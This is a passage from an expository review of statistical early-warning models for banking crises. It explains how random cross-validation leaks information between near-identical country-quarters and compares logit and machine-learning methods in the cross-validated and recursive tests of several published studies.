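Another way to get more crises is to use older data. Pigini cites work by Schularick and Taylor with data from 1870 to 2008, in which every country had at least one crisis year. They could therefore estimate country effects without dropping any countries, and including these effects greatly improved on the pooled model. But using a longer history means assuming that a country resembles its own past, which may be no safer than assuming that it resembles its neighbours. Before 1914 many countries were on the gold standard, and strict regulation after the Second World War meant there were hardly any banking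 crises for a quarter of a century. Those decades add many calm years in which an indicator's normal level may have been very different from today's.

The relationships may change even within 17 years. When Fuertes and Kalotychou estimated a separate model for each year from 1984 to 2000, the coefficient on GDP growth ranged from −18 to +18, so faster growth seemed to lower the risk of a crisis in some years and raise it in others. Much of this variation could be noise, since a formal test did not reject the hypothesis that the indicators' effects were constant. However, the test covered more than 200 restrictions at once, so it might have missed a real change.

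Older crises can still help estimate today's threshold if they get less weight. Suppose a country's right threshold drifts by a typical 3 percentage points per decade. With the noise from the earlier example, a crisis ten years ago estimates today's threshold with an error variance of 36 + 9 = 45. For a crisis 130 years ago, the variance is 36 + 13 × 9 = 153, so it should get less than a third of the weight of the more recent crisis.

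## Cross-validation studies and how they can mislead

With data on only a few waves of crises, the two simple ways to test a model both have serious flaws. Scoring the model on the crises used to fit it rewards overfitting, and testing it on later years usually means relying on a single wave. Cross-validation is a compromise in which the researcher fits the model several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data and scoring the model on that part, so every crisis is used for both fitting and testing. The scores are reliable only if the part left out is independent of the rest, and the standard way of dividing the data does not achieve this with financial crises.

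### Ten folds, step by step

The table used by Beutel and colleagues has 1,779 rows, one for each country and quarter. Each row contains ten indicators and a label, either pre-crisis or calm. To cross-validate a model on this table with ten folds, a researcher would:

1. Assign the rows at random to ten groups, known as folds, of about 178 rows each.
2. Set the first fold aside, then fit the model and choose the threshold on the other nine.
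3. Apply the model and threshold to the first fold, and count the hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
5. Add up the ten sets of counts and calculate one score.

Each fold would have about 17 pre-crisis quarters, too few for a steady miss rate, which is a good reason to add up the counts across folds before scoring. The researcher uses the ten fitted models only to compute the score, then fits the model once more to all the rows to produce actual warnings.

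Cross-validation works well when the observations are independent. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, simulated an event with a 5 per cent probability and 90 unrelated predictors. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a random selection of observations and predictors. A random forest can fit noise very closely, but ten-fold cross-validation correctly scored this one close to guessing.

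### Near-copies in the fitting data

Crisis data are different because neighbouring rows are very similar. Spain's crisis began in the first quarter of 2009, so its pre-crisis window ran from the start of 2006 to the end of 2007. Suppose the random draw puts Spain's row for 2006Q3 in the first fold. Each of the other seven quarters in the window has a 90 per cent chance of landing in another fold, so on average about six of them are in the fitting data, labelled pre-crisis. Spanish credit and house prices were much the same in 2006Q2 as in 2006Q3, and annual growth rates for consecutive quarters share three of their four quarters. Ireland's row for 2006Q3 is probably in the fitting data too, with the same label and the same oil price. A model can therefore classify the Spanish row correctly by matching it to its neighbours, even if it contains no pattern that would apply to the next crisis.

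Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, use the term leakage for a false relationship between predictors and outcome caused by how researchers collect, divide or prepare data. They gathered reviews that had found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers in total. In their classification, dependence between the fitting and test data is leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. Randomly splitting quarters between the two sets can therefore cause leakage in crisis prediction, because no policymaker needs to know whether Spain was in danger in 2006Q3 given that it was in danger in 2006Q2 and 2006Q4.

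A rule with no economic content shows how much leakage can raise a score. The rule gives each held-out row the label of the same country's most recent earlier row in the fitting data. In an eight-quarter pre-crisis window, it misses the first quarter, and occasionally the second if both are in the same fold. It also gives about one false alarm when a country returns to the data after a crisis. With 22 full windows and 1,608 calm quarters, it misses about 14 per cent of pre-crisis quarters and gives false alarms in under 2 per cent of calm ones. Its relative usefulness is about 0.85 at equal weights, well above the 0.6 that a perfect forecaster could expect in Beutel and colleagues' thought experiment.

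### Holding out crises, countries and years

The remedy is to keep related rows in the same fold, a method known as block cross-validation. Different blocks prevent different kinds of leakage:

| Rows held out together | Leakage this prevents | Leakage that remains | Crises left for fitting (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random rows) | None | Adjacent quarters, other countries in the wave | Parts of nearly all 22 |
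| One crisis episode and the calm years around it | Copying from the same pre-crisis window | Other countries in the wave | 21 |
| One country | Recognising a country by lasting traits, such as high debt | Other countries in the wave | Usually 20 or 21 |
| A block of years in all countries | Copying from the same wave | Lessons from later crises | 14 if the block covers either big wave |

Held-out blocks of years also need gaps around them. If a block starts in 2004Q1, whether 2003Q4 is labeled pre-crisis depends on whether a crisis began between 2005Q1 and 2006Q4, so the label contains information about events inside the block. Dropping the 12 quarters before the block removes this overlap. A four-quarter gap after the block does the same for annual growth rates. Deviations from a slow-moving trend are harder to separate because they depend on values from many years earlier.

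Even with gaps, the researcher may be fitting a model to the crises of 2008 and testing it on those of 1991. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage too if the model is meant to predict the future. They also warn that handling dependence in general is hard, because researchers often don't know which observations depend on each other.

Using blocks leaves fewer crises in each fit. Holding out either of the two big waves removes eight of the 22, but this loses less information than the count suggests. If the crises within a wave have a correlation of 0.5, as in the first section's illustration, the full sample is equivalent to nine or ten independent crises, and the eight held out account for fewer than two of those. Random folds therefore only seem to preserve more evidence. A harder problem is that some blocks of years contain no crises, so they test only for false alarms.

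### Separate data for tuning

Researchers often choose a model's settings, such as the number of trees in a forest, by trying many combinations before the final fit and keeping the one with the best cross-validated score. If they then report that score as the model's performance, it will be too high even without near-copies. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good and that each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 20 will on average look 0.19 better than it is. In practice, the scores of different settings are correlated, so the excess is usually smaller.

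Nested cross-validation uses different held-out data for choosing a model's settings and for testing it. The researcher sets aside one outer fold, divides the remaining data into inner folds, and uses only those to choose the settings. The researcher then refits the chosen model to all the inner folds and uses it to make predictions for the outer fold. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 12 settings, this takes 10 × (10 × 12 + 1) = 1,210 fits. The shortage of crises is usually a bigger obstacle than computing time. If an outer fold holds out the 2007–08 wave and an inner fold holds out the 1987–91 wave, only six of the 22 crises are left for fitting.

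Any other step that uses the labels, such as choosing indicators or thresholds, also has to happen inside the folds. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg demonstrated this with down-sampling, which discards most of the non-events so that the rare events count for more when the model is fitted. When they down-sampled only the fitting data in each round, the useless predictors again scored close to their true value. When they down-sampled once, before dividing the data, the scores were much too high, because the test folds no longer had a realistic share of events.

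Beutel and colleagues avoided the problem by using cross-validation only for tuning. They designed their folds to allow for correlation over time and between countries, tuned on data from before the third quarter of 2005, and scored the models on later quarters.

### A random forest with an AUC of 0.94

Alessi and Detken, whose worldwide credit measure appeared in earlier sections, later used a random forest in *Identifying excessive credit growth and leverage* to find the most important indicators of banking crises. They then grew a single decision tree on those indicators to obtain thresholds that a policymaker could read off. In their presentation of the results, the forest has an AUC of 0.94 and an out-of-sample misclassification rate of 7 per cent. That error rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never warned would misclassify just under 10 per cent of the quarters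 in Beutel and colleagues' sample.

Two logit models in the same study had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.93. With 20 independent crises, a standard approximation puts the sampling error of the forest's AUC of 0.94 at about 0.04. Errors partly cancel when two models are tested on the same crises, but a lead of 0.01 over the better logit is still very weak evidence for ranking the forest first.

Beutel and colleagues object that these scores come from k-fold cross-validation and that values so close to 1 suggest inflation. In their experience, cross-validated scores are often closer to in-sample performance than to performance on later data. The objection is plausible, but a high AUC does not prove leakage, since a good model of a fairly predictable event could also reach 0.94. Leakage raises the scores of flexible methods more, because they can fit small groups of similar rows. A logit with one coefficient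 per indicator has much less scope to do so, yet it scored within 0.01 of the forest, which is evidence against leakage.

The policymaker would also be using the single tree rather than the forest, and single trees tend to be much less stable. To score the tree fairly, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure in each fold, including the forest's selection of indicators.

### A contest between twelve methods

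The most detailed comparison is in *Toward robust early-warning models*, where Holopainen and Sarlin tested 12 methods on 15 European Union countries, using 14 indicators and quarterly data from 1976 to 2014. The sample contained 15 banking crises. They set μ at 0.8, so missing one pre-crisis quarter counted as much as four false alarms. They used ten-fold cross-validation on random rows, first to tune the methods and then to score them. They also ran a recursive test from 2005 onwards, re-estimating each model every quarter, and repeated this test on 500 resampled versions of the fitting data.

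Relative usefulness varied widely between the tests:

| Method | Cross-validation | Recursive test | Recursive test, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Single decision tree | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Logit | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Signals approach | 0.06 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
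| Average of all methods | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The k-nearest neighbours method, which won the cross-validated comparison, is also the method most able to benefit from near-copies. It finds the k rows in the fitting data that most resemble a new row and uses the share that are pre-crisis as the crisis probability. Tuning selected k = 2. For Spain in 2006Q3, the two most similar rows are probably the quarters just before and just after, and at least one of them is in the fitting data 99 per cent of the time. Several of the indicators, such as government debt relative to GDP, differ greatly between countries and change slowly, so a country's adjacent quarters are easy to match. The copying rule described earlier would score about 0.83 with these weights, far above the logit's 0.54. Leakage probably affected the tuning as well, because holding out whole crises together would have given less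 reason to prefer such a small k.

Holopainen and Sarlin warn that correlation between the folds can make flexible methods look too good, and they use the recursive test as a check. Machine learning methods still took five of the top six places in that test, and the logit came seventh. But in the main version of the test, the fitting data included recent quarters with labels that nobody could have known at the time. In 2006Q3, for example, a forecaster could not have known that Spain's previous quarter was pre-crisis. When they dropped the most recent three years from each fit, average relative usefulness fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The order of the methods hardly changed, and the conventional methods lost slightly more than the machine learning ones, which suggests that these labels alone did not produce the ranking.

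A more basic limitation is that the data did not cover enough separate waves of crises. The cross-validated sample had 93 pre-crisis quarters with complete data, and the recursive test, which started in 2005, had 91. The sample therefore included almost nothing from earlier crises, and cross-validation mostly tested whether a model fitted to part of the 2008 wave could identify the rest of it. On a larger sample, Beutel and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with the logit model performing better.

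The choice of μ is also a simpler explanation for the signals approach's poor result than a lack of information in the indicators. Holopainen and Sarlin report that most indicators scored much higher when μ was about 0.92, the share of calm quarters in the sample.

### Error margins and combined models

To measure uncertainty about their rankings, Holopainen and Sarlin repeated the cross-validation 500 times with different random folds. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.92 with a standard error of 0.016, and the logit averaged 0.54 with a standard error of 0.018. These standard errors are small compared with the gap between the methods, but they measure only the variation from how the data were divided into folds, because all 500 repetitions used the same crises. They give almost no information about how the ranking would change with a different set of crises.

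The resampled recursive test drew countries at random and then blocks of consecutive quarters, which preserves more of the dependence in the data. The standard errors rose to 0.13 for nearest neighbours and 0.14 for the logit, and the gap between the two methods shrank to 0.17, which is no longer significant. Nearly all the single methods fell into one large group that the test could not separate.

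Holopainen and Sarlin tested four ways of combining models: a majority vote, a plain average of the estimated probabilities, an average giving more weight to methods with better in-sample scores, and a rule that picks the method with the best in-sample score. None of the four beat nearest neighbours in cross-validation. But in the resampled recursive test, the weighted average scored 0.67 and the plain average 0.64, compared with 0.39 for the best single method and 0.29 for the majority vote. Averaging helps because different methods make different mistakes, and because the researcher doesn't have to guess which method will do best next time. It can't remove an error that all the methods share, such as leakage from the same fitting data.

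They also estimated the uncertainty around each warning and marked a quarter for further investigation if its crisis probability was not significantly different from the threshold. In Britain, this would have flagged possible danger four quarters earlier than the plain signal. When they repeated the cross-validation without these uncertain quarters, four methods achieved a perfect relative usefulness of 1. The exclusions removed three-fourths of the data, and one type of neural network classified all of its remaining 287 quarters correctly. Dropping borderline cases will raise a score, but perfect prediction of financial crises is hard to believe, and leakage is the most likely explanation.

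### A published result on civil war

Civil wars, like financial crises, are rare and cluster in time, and political scientists have also tried to predict them with machine learning. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) reported that a random forest predicted the start of civil wars significantly better than three versions of logit. Their data covered 7,140 country-years from 1945 to 2000, and the forest's AUC was 0.91.

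Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found that the published code used cross-validation to tune the forest, but then calculated the AUC from predictions for the same data the forest had been fitted to. They fitted the model to the years up to 1989, which had 88 civil war onsets in 5,299 country-years, and tested it on 1990 to 2000, which had 28 onsets in 1,841. They measured performance with PR-AUC, which depends on how many of the warnings are correct and is roughly the share of events if the model guesses at random. The forest scored 0.43 when evaluated in the published way. The same forest scored 0.07 on the later years, where guessing would score about 0.015.

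Neunhoeffer and Sternberg present the drop from 0.43 to 0.07 as the result of using one cross-validation for both tuning and scoring, and Beutel and colleagues cite it that way. But the 0.43 is a tuned model's in-sample score, so the drop shows what happens when a researcher mistakes such a score for a cross-validated one. The bias from reporting the best cross-validated score would normally be much smaller.

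In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) admitted significant errors but stood by their findings. They said a team member had posted the wrong code for a separate test on years after 2000, and that a reconstruction gave very similar results. They also objected to dividing the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars unusually sharply. For support, they cited a study by Colaresi and Mahmood that also favoured random forests.

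Kapoor and Narayanan later found leakage in both papers. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values using the fitting and test data together, and Colaresi and Mahmood had reused a dataset with values filled in this way. After correcting such errors, Kapoor and Narayanan found that complex models did not predict civil war substantially better than logit in any of the four papers they examined. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone. Crisis researchers face the same risk whenever they fill gaps in their data, for example by interpolating a monthly value from the quarterly figures on either side.

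### The case for cross-validation

A single split by date avoids most of these leaks, but it wastes data. When Beutel and colleagues tested their models on the years after mid-2005, they had about 300 quarters to score, around 60 of them pre-crisis, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 dominated the results. They used the crises of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s only to fit the models. A model could do well in such a test because its indicators happened to suit 2008. Cross-validation with blocks of years would also show how a model performs on the wave of 1987–91 when fitted to the other crises.

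The choice of date can matter a great deal too, as the dispute over 1989 shows. Researchers can also overfit to the test period. If they try many settings and keep the one that would have predicted 2008, they have used the later data to fit the model. Holopainen and Sarlin did not tune their models on the recursive test for this reason.

More crises make both kinds of test more informative. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) tried to predict crises one to two years ahead, using annual data for 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016, with 90 crises in 2,499 country-years. They left out crisis years, the four years after each crisis, the world wars and most of the 1930s. The models were a logit, a single decision tree, random forests, a variant called extremely randomised trees, support vector machines and neural networks.

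All the machine learning methods except the single tree beat the logit. The best method, extremely randomised trees, had a false alarm rate of 18 per cent when it caught 80 per cent of the crises, compared with 31 per cent for the logit when it caught the same share. At equal weights, their relative usefulness was 0.62 and 0.49. These figures are more believable than the near-perfect scores from the European quarterly data, and the gain would matter to a policymaker who has to justify every unnecessary intervention.

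Annual data contain fewer near-copies, since each crisis has only two pre-crisis years. But two of the strongest predictors were global credit growth and the global yield curve, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates across countries. Global indicators have about the same value for every country in a given year, so a flexible model can infer the year from them. If some countries' rows for 2006 are in the fitting data and others are in the test fold, the model can use the year to classify the test rows.

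Forecasting tests rule out that shortcut because the model has only earlier data. Bluwstein and colleagues found that most of the machine learning models also outperformed the logit in these tests. This is better evidence for the flexible methods than any of the cross-validated rankings. It also fits the idea that such methods need more crises than the post-1970 samples contain, although the long record includes periods with very different financial systems. Their best models signalled the 2007–08 crisis and gave different readings for different countries, which a model that had only identified a dangerous year could not have done.

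## Recursive tests on later crises

Before relying on a model, a policymaker will want to know how it would have performed in earlier years. In a recursive evaluation, a researcher re-estimates the model at each past date using only earlier data, then scores its forecast from that date. Beutel and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on banking crises. In their test, several models that had fitted the past almost perfectly were useless for forecasting.

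### One quarter at a time

At each date in the test, a researcher has to:

1. Collect the indicators for every country up to that date.
2. Find the past quarters that were already known to be pre-crisis or calm.
3. Fit the model to those quarters and choose the threshold on them.
4. Apply the model and threshold to the current quarter in each country, and record any warnings.
5. Move forward one quarter and start again.

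The researcher counts the hits and false alarms at the end, using what happened later.

Step 2 must use only labels that were known at the time. If the pre-crisis window starts 12 quarters before a crisis, a quarter is calm only if no crisis begins in the next three years. In 2006Q1, a forecaster could be sure of that only for quarters up to 2003Q1, so the data used to fit the model has to end there. A researcher working later has a label for every quarter and can easily leave in the rows after 2003Q1, which lets the model learn from crises that had not yet happened.

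Pre-crisis labels become available sooner than calm ones, which can mislead a model. When Britain's crisis began in 2007Q3, a forecaster could immediately label the British quarters from 2004Q3 to 2006Q2 as pre-crisis, but could not yet label any German quarter after 2004Q3. At the end of 2008, every labelled quarter after 2005 would have been pre-crisis, and a flexible model could have mistaken anything typical of 2006 for a sign of danger.

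In *Early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Huynh and Uebelmesser (2022) tested whether political indicators, such as the government's ideology and the leader's time in office, improve a logit model for 32 advanced economies. They treated the three years before a crisis as pre-crisis, and fitted the model to data from 1975 to 2005 to forecast 2006. But the label for 2005 depends on crises up to 2008, so the model used information that was not available in 2006. They acknowledge that 2005 was already a pre-crisis year, and explain that stopping at 2004 would have left too few observations. Even 2004 would have been too late, since its label depends on crises up to 2007.

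Despite this help, the model did worse as the tests became more realistic. Its AUC was 0.91 on the data used to fit it, 0.87 in cross-validation, 0.86 for 2006 and 0.79 for 2007. The last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.99, so little can be inferred from it about the model's quality. The political indicators improved in-sample performance by a small but statistically significant amount, but did not significantly improve the forecasts.

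### Near-perfect fits that failed

Beutel and colleagues avoided the trap. They tested five methods on the period from 2005Q3 to 2016Q4, which gave them 301 quarters to score, 60 of them pre-crisis. The table shows relative usefulness at equal weights for the models with all ten indicators, with 90 per cent confidence bands in brackets:

| Method | In-sample | Recursive test | Hits (of 60) | False alarms (of 241) |
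|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 (0.29 to 0.66) | 0.605 (0.48 to 0.73) | 45 | 35 |
| Single decision tree | 0.674 (0.41 to 0.88) | 0.126 (0.01 to 0.25) | 18 | 42 |
| Random forest | 0.990 (0.67 to 1.00) | −0.003 (−0.13 to 0.12) | 10 | 41 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.955 (0.66 to 1.00) | −0.062 (−0.14 to 0.02) | 4 | 31 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 (0.57 to 1.00) | −0.186 (−0.31 to −0.06) | 9 | 81 |

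The logit fit the in-sample data worst but gave the best forecasts. The random forest gave warnings in 17 per cent of pre-crisis quarters and 17 per cent of calm quarters, which is no better than chance. Nearest neighbours and the support vector machine gave warnings more often in calm quarters than in pre-crisis ones. All four machine learning methods did significantly worse than the logit.

The logit's score rose from 0.511 to 0.605. A model cannot be expected to forecast better than it fits, so the rise means that the test period happened to suit this logit better than the whole sample did on average.

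Beutel and colleagues also fitted each method to three smaller groups of indicators. The random forest's in-sample score was at least 0.956 for every group, while its recursive scores ranged from −0.274 to 0.246. Its fit was therefore no guide to which indicators would be useful. The logit's in-sample scores were much lower, but they put the groups in the right order:

| Indicators | Logit, in-sample | Logit, recursive | Random forest, in-sample | Random forest, recursive |
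|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic | 0.202 | −0.236 | 0.956 | −0.274 |
| Credit and asset prices | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.959 | 0.246 |
| External | 0.390 | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.117 |
| All ten | 0.511 | 0.605 | 0.990 | −0.003 |

The macroeconomic group consists of GDP, inflation, the short-term real interest rate and investment relative to GDP. Every method failed with these indicators. The random forest raised 66 false alarms and gave no warning in any of the 60 pre-crisis quarters, and the logit flagged only seven. Using a simple model does not prevent this failure when the indicators behave differently before the next crisis. Economies looked calm in the years before 2008, with low inflation and low interest rates, which probably differed from the pre-crisis patterns in the data used to train the models.

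The single tree did worst with this group, with a relative usefulness of −0.605. It gave warnings in 8 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters and 178 of the 241 calm ones, which is hard to reconcile with its reported AUC of 0.82. Some statistical software uses the outcomes to set whether high or low values count as dangerous, which would give a very bad ranking a high AUC. Relative usefulness is the safer measure here because it is based on the warnings that a policymaker would have received.

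### Fewer years and another list of crises

Beutel and colleagues repeated the test without the 1970s, when heavy financial regulation may have made the indicators behave differently. This removed about a sixth of the observations and three of the 13 crises before 2007. The logit's usefulness fell from 0.605 to 0.505, and the single tree's from 0.126 to −0.195. They conclude that a longer sample matters more than a more uniform one. The evidence is modest, because the logit's two confidence bands overlap for most of their length.

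Replacing their list of crises with Laeven and Valencia's database changed the results more. The test then ended in 2012 and had 131 quarters, 68 per cent of them pre-crisis. Pre-crisis quarters were so rare in the years used for fitting that the logit's threshold was only 3.5 per cent. With all ten indicators, the logit still came first with a usefulness of 0.527, while the random forest scored 0.062 and nearest neighbours −0.147. With only credit and asset prices, however, the logit's score fell from 0.368 to 0.089, and nearest neighbours did best with 0.305. The logit's lead is therefore fairly secure with the full set of indicators but much less so with smaller sets.

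### How accurate could a model be?

Beutel and colleagues argue that a near-perfect fit is itself a warning sign. In their thought experiment from the first section, with true risks of 80 and 20 per cent, even perfect knowledge of the risks gave a score of only 0.6. The same reasoning works for any pattern of risk. Let p be the true probability that a quarter is pre-crisis, and P₁ the average of p over all quarters. At equal weights, the best policy is to warn whenever p is above P₁, and in a large sample its relative usefulness is

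(average of |p − P₁|) / [2P₁(1 − P₁)].

In the thought experiment, p is always 0.3 away from its average of 0.5, so the highest achievable score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. For a more realistic example, suppose that a fifth of all quarters have a 40 per cent risk and the rest have a 2.5 per cent risk. The average risk is then 10 per cent, about the share in the crisis data, and the highest achievable score is 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67. With that score, the forecaster catches 80 per cent of pre-crisis quarters and raises false alarms in 13 per cent of calm ones.

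The random forest reached 0.990 in-sample by giving a warning in all 171 pre-crisis quarters and only 16 calm ones. If that reflected real predictability, a crisis would follow more than nine in ten warnings one to three years later, and none would come without a warning. The logit fitted to the full sample never estimated a risk above 90 per cent, because that would require all the important indicators to be about two standard deviations from their averages at the same time.

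Beutel and colleagues support the argument with a simulated economy by Boissay, Collard and Smets, in which credit booms cause crises. Forecasters who used the true crisis probabilities from that economy still missed about a third of the crises. A logit fitted to the simulated history did almost as well, so no other method could have improved on it by much. But that result depends on the simulated economy being simple enough for a logit to describe, and real economies may not be.

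The true limit for real crises is unknown, and a lucky forecaster can exceed it when there are few crises. A high in-sample score also doesn't prove that a method will forecast badly. Random forests nearly always fit their training data closely, even when they forecast well, as Bluwstein and colleagues found they did for crises since 1870. The argument shows that 0.990 is worthless as an estimate of accuracy, but the evidence against the forest in this application comes from the recursive test.

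### Why an earlier contest had the opposite result

In the recursive test in Holopainen and Sarlin's *Toward robust early-warning models*, nearest neighbours had a relative usefulness of 0.78 and the logit 0.48. This study and the one by Beutel and colleagues covered similar countries, used the same pre-crisis window and started their tests within a quarter of each other. They weighted errors differently, but that doesn't explain the contradiction. When Holopainen and Sarlin's scores are recalculated with equal weights on the two error rates, as in Beutel and colleagues, nearest neighbours get 0.84 and the logit 0.53, which slightly widens the gap.

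Beutel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data used for fitting. Since more than 95 per cent of Holopainen and Sarlin's pre-crisis quarters fell inside the test window, the results depended heavily on the few earlier ones. In the larger sample, nearly 60 per cent of the pre-crisis quarters, from 13 crises, were available for the first fit. This explanation is convincing but is still a conjecture, since nobody has run both sets of methods on both datasets.

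The score of 0.78 is also puzzling, because a method can hardly do that well after learning from a handful of examples. The trap described above probably explains it. Holopainen and Sarlin kept the recent quarters in the fit in their main test, so nearest neighbours could match each country to its own previous quarters. They defend this choice with the example of an indicator that signalled every crisis in 2008 but none of the earlier ones. If the fit left out the recent quarters, the indicator would do badly in the test, and a researcher might wrongly discard it. That is a good reason to keep the quarters when choosing indicators for the future, but a forecaster in 2006 would have had no evidence for that indicator, and a recursive test should reflect this.

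The ranking stayed much the same when they removed those quarters, so the labels cannot be the whole explanation. They also had to drop one indicator from this version because its data were too sparse, and dropping it may have brought some earlier crises back into the sample.

The two studies also tuned their methods differently. Holopainen and Sarlin chose two nearest neighbours by tuning on the whole sample, including the crises in the test. Beutel and colleagues tuned only on earlier data and chose 15 for the model with all indicators. However, they left out neural networks, which had come third in the earlier comparison, because they judged that tuning them would take too much computing time.

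### One wave of crises

The 301 quarters in the test provide much less evidence than 301 independent observations would. According to the crisis dates that Beutel and colleagues list, the 60 pre-crisis quarters belong to nine crises. Eight of these began between 2007Q3 and 2009Q1, and the ninth was Italy's in 2011. Of the 60 quarters, 49 came before any of the nine crises had started. Re-estimating the models every quarter therefore made little difference to the main result, which was in effect one forecast of a single wave of crises, made by models fitted to crises up to 2001.

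The calm quarters are just as concentrated. By the same dates, 191 of the 241 come from the six countries that had no crisis in this period: Belgium, Finland, Germany, Japan, Norway and Sweden. None is later than mid-2013, because a quarter counts as calm only if three crisis-free years follow it. The test therefore largely measures whether a model can tell these six countries from the other nine.

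The confidence bands in the first table do not account for this kind of luck, because Beutel and colleagues resampled the data used for fitting but scored every version of a model on the same nine crises. As a rough estimate, if each country counts as one observation, a rule unrelated to crises that flags seven of the 15 would have an average usefulness of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The logit's 0.605 would still be unusual by this estimate. The scores of the four other methods, between −0.19 and 0.13, would all be consistent with no predictive power, so their ranking would not show which method predicts better.

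The logit may also have done well in its test by luck. Its most important indicator was the current account balance, followed by credit, investment and house prices. Before 2008, Spain, Portugal, Britain and the United States had current account deficits, while Germany, Japan, Norway and Sweden had large surpluses. The next wave of crises may not divide countries by their current account balances.

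Beutel and colleagues provide a way to check this by reversing the test. They fitted the logit to the quarters from 2005Q3 onwards and used it to "predict" the earlier ones:

| Fitted to | Scored on | Relative usefulness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters before 2005Q3 | Later quarters | 0.692 | 0.88 |
| Later quarters | Quarters before 2005Q3 | 0.273 | 0.68 |

They point out that the reverse test is very hard, because the model has to predict 83 per cent of the data from the other 17 per cent, and pre-crisis quarters were much more common in the later period. That difference in frequency affected the threshold, which was 8 per cent in the forward test and 39 per cent in the reverse one. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell a long way. A model trained only on the 2008 wave appears to be a mediocre predictor of the crises of the 1970s to 1990s, and it could be a mediocre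 predictor of the next ones as well.

Even the score of 0.692 is probably a little too high. The fit for that row apparently included 12 quarters from 2004 and early 2005 that count as pre-crisis only because of the crises in 2007 and 2008. That may be why a model fitted once did better than the one Beutel and colleagues re-estimated every quarter.

Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of indicators. Beutel and colleagues fixed theirs in advance, but they already knew how the 2008 crisis had unfolded. But most of the indicators were familiar by 2005. External imbalances were prominent in the early warning studies of the 1990s, and economists had linked credit and asset price booms to crises long before that.

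This defence is less persuasive for the choice of data transformations. For credit and house prices, Beutel and colleagues measured deviations from a very slow-moving trend, citing research on long financial cycles that came out after the crisis. When they used simple growth rates instead, the logit's usefulness fell from 0.605 to 0.485. The logit still beat the other methods, but a forecaster in 2005 might well have picked growth rates.

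The logit's coefficients changed little as the crisis entered the data, which counts in its favour. The coefficient on the credit gap was 0.53 in the full sample, and its standard deviation across the recursive estimates was only 0.03. Successive estimates look stable because they share most of their data, but a wave of nine crises could have moved them much further if it had contradicted the earlier ones. However, Sarlin and von Schweinitz got negative scores when they tested another logit recursively on the same global crisis, so the method alone does not guarantee a good forecast.

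A policymaker could also act only on the clearest signals. When Beutel and colleagues kept only the 139 of 301 quarters in which the estimated risk differed significantly from the threshold, the logit's false alarms fell from 35 to 5 and its usefulness rose to 0.80. They suggest further investigation in the remaining quarters, which were more than half of the total.

### Combining models and updating the weights

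Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2020) argue in *Answering the Queen* that a combination of machine learning methods may still work where single methods fail. They take a weighted average of the forecasts from different models, which they call "experts", and change the weights over time according to how well each model has done. They report that the combined forecasts predicted systemic crises three years ahead, out-of-sample, with few false signals relative to correct ones in most cases.

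In the simplest scheme of this kind, every expert starts with the same weight. When the outcome of a quarter becomes known, the researcher multiplies each expert's weight by

e^(−η × loss),

where the loss is the squared error of the forecast and η sets the speed of learning. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose one expert had put the risk at 60 per cent and another at 10 per cent in a quarter that turned out to be pre-crisis. Their losses are 0.16 and 0.81. With η = 0.5, the first expert's weight rises from 50 to 58 per cent.

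With this approach, a researcher does not have to decide in advance which method is best. The experts can include a logit, so good results from a combination do not contradict those of Beutel and colleagues. The weights can also adapt if the causes of crises change. With N experts and η = 0.5, the combination's total squared error is mathematically guaranteed to be no more than 2 ln N above that of the best single expert, for any sequence of events.

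Crises are so rare that the guarantee is weak in practice. With 20 experts, the maximum excess is about 6, or 0.13 per quarter over the 46 quarters from 2005Q3 to 2016Q4 in one country. In a country where a tenth of quarters were pre-crisis, always forecasting a 10 per cent risk would give an average squared error of only 0.09. The combination could therefore do much worse than this uninformative forecast without violating the guarantee. The guarantee becomes useful over hundreds of quarters, but few countries have records that long.

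The weights can also overfit. If the two experts in the example repeated their forecasts through all eight quarters of a pre-crisis window, the first would end up with 93 per cent of the weight. The formula counts these quarters as eight separate observations, although they come from one crisis. Learning is also slow, because a forecaster may have to wait three years to find out whether a quarter was calm. Before 2007, the weights could have reflected only how the experts had done in earlier waves.

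Averaging can help even if the weights carry little information. The four combinations that Holopainen and Sarlin tested had an average relative usefulness of 0.77 in the recursive test. When they removed the labels that a forecaster could not have known, this fell to 0.67, still far above the 0.32 for single methods. This stricter test provides the best support for combinations in their study, but it covers only the 2008 wave, and the settings were tuned on that same wave.

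### An AUC of 0.99

Bei and Zhu (2026) report much higher accuracy in *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators*, published in *Informatica*. They compared penalised logit models, which shrink their coefficients to limit overfitting, with tree-based methods and a neural network. The best logit had an AUC of 0.99 at a horizon of 18 months on the holdout, the data kept out of fitting and tuning for a final test. Like Beutel and colleagues, they conclude that simple models can match or beat complex ones when crises are rare.

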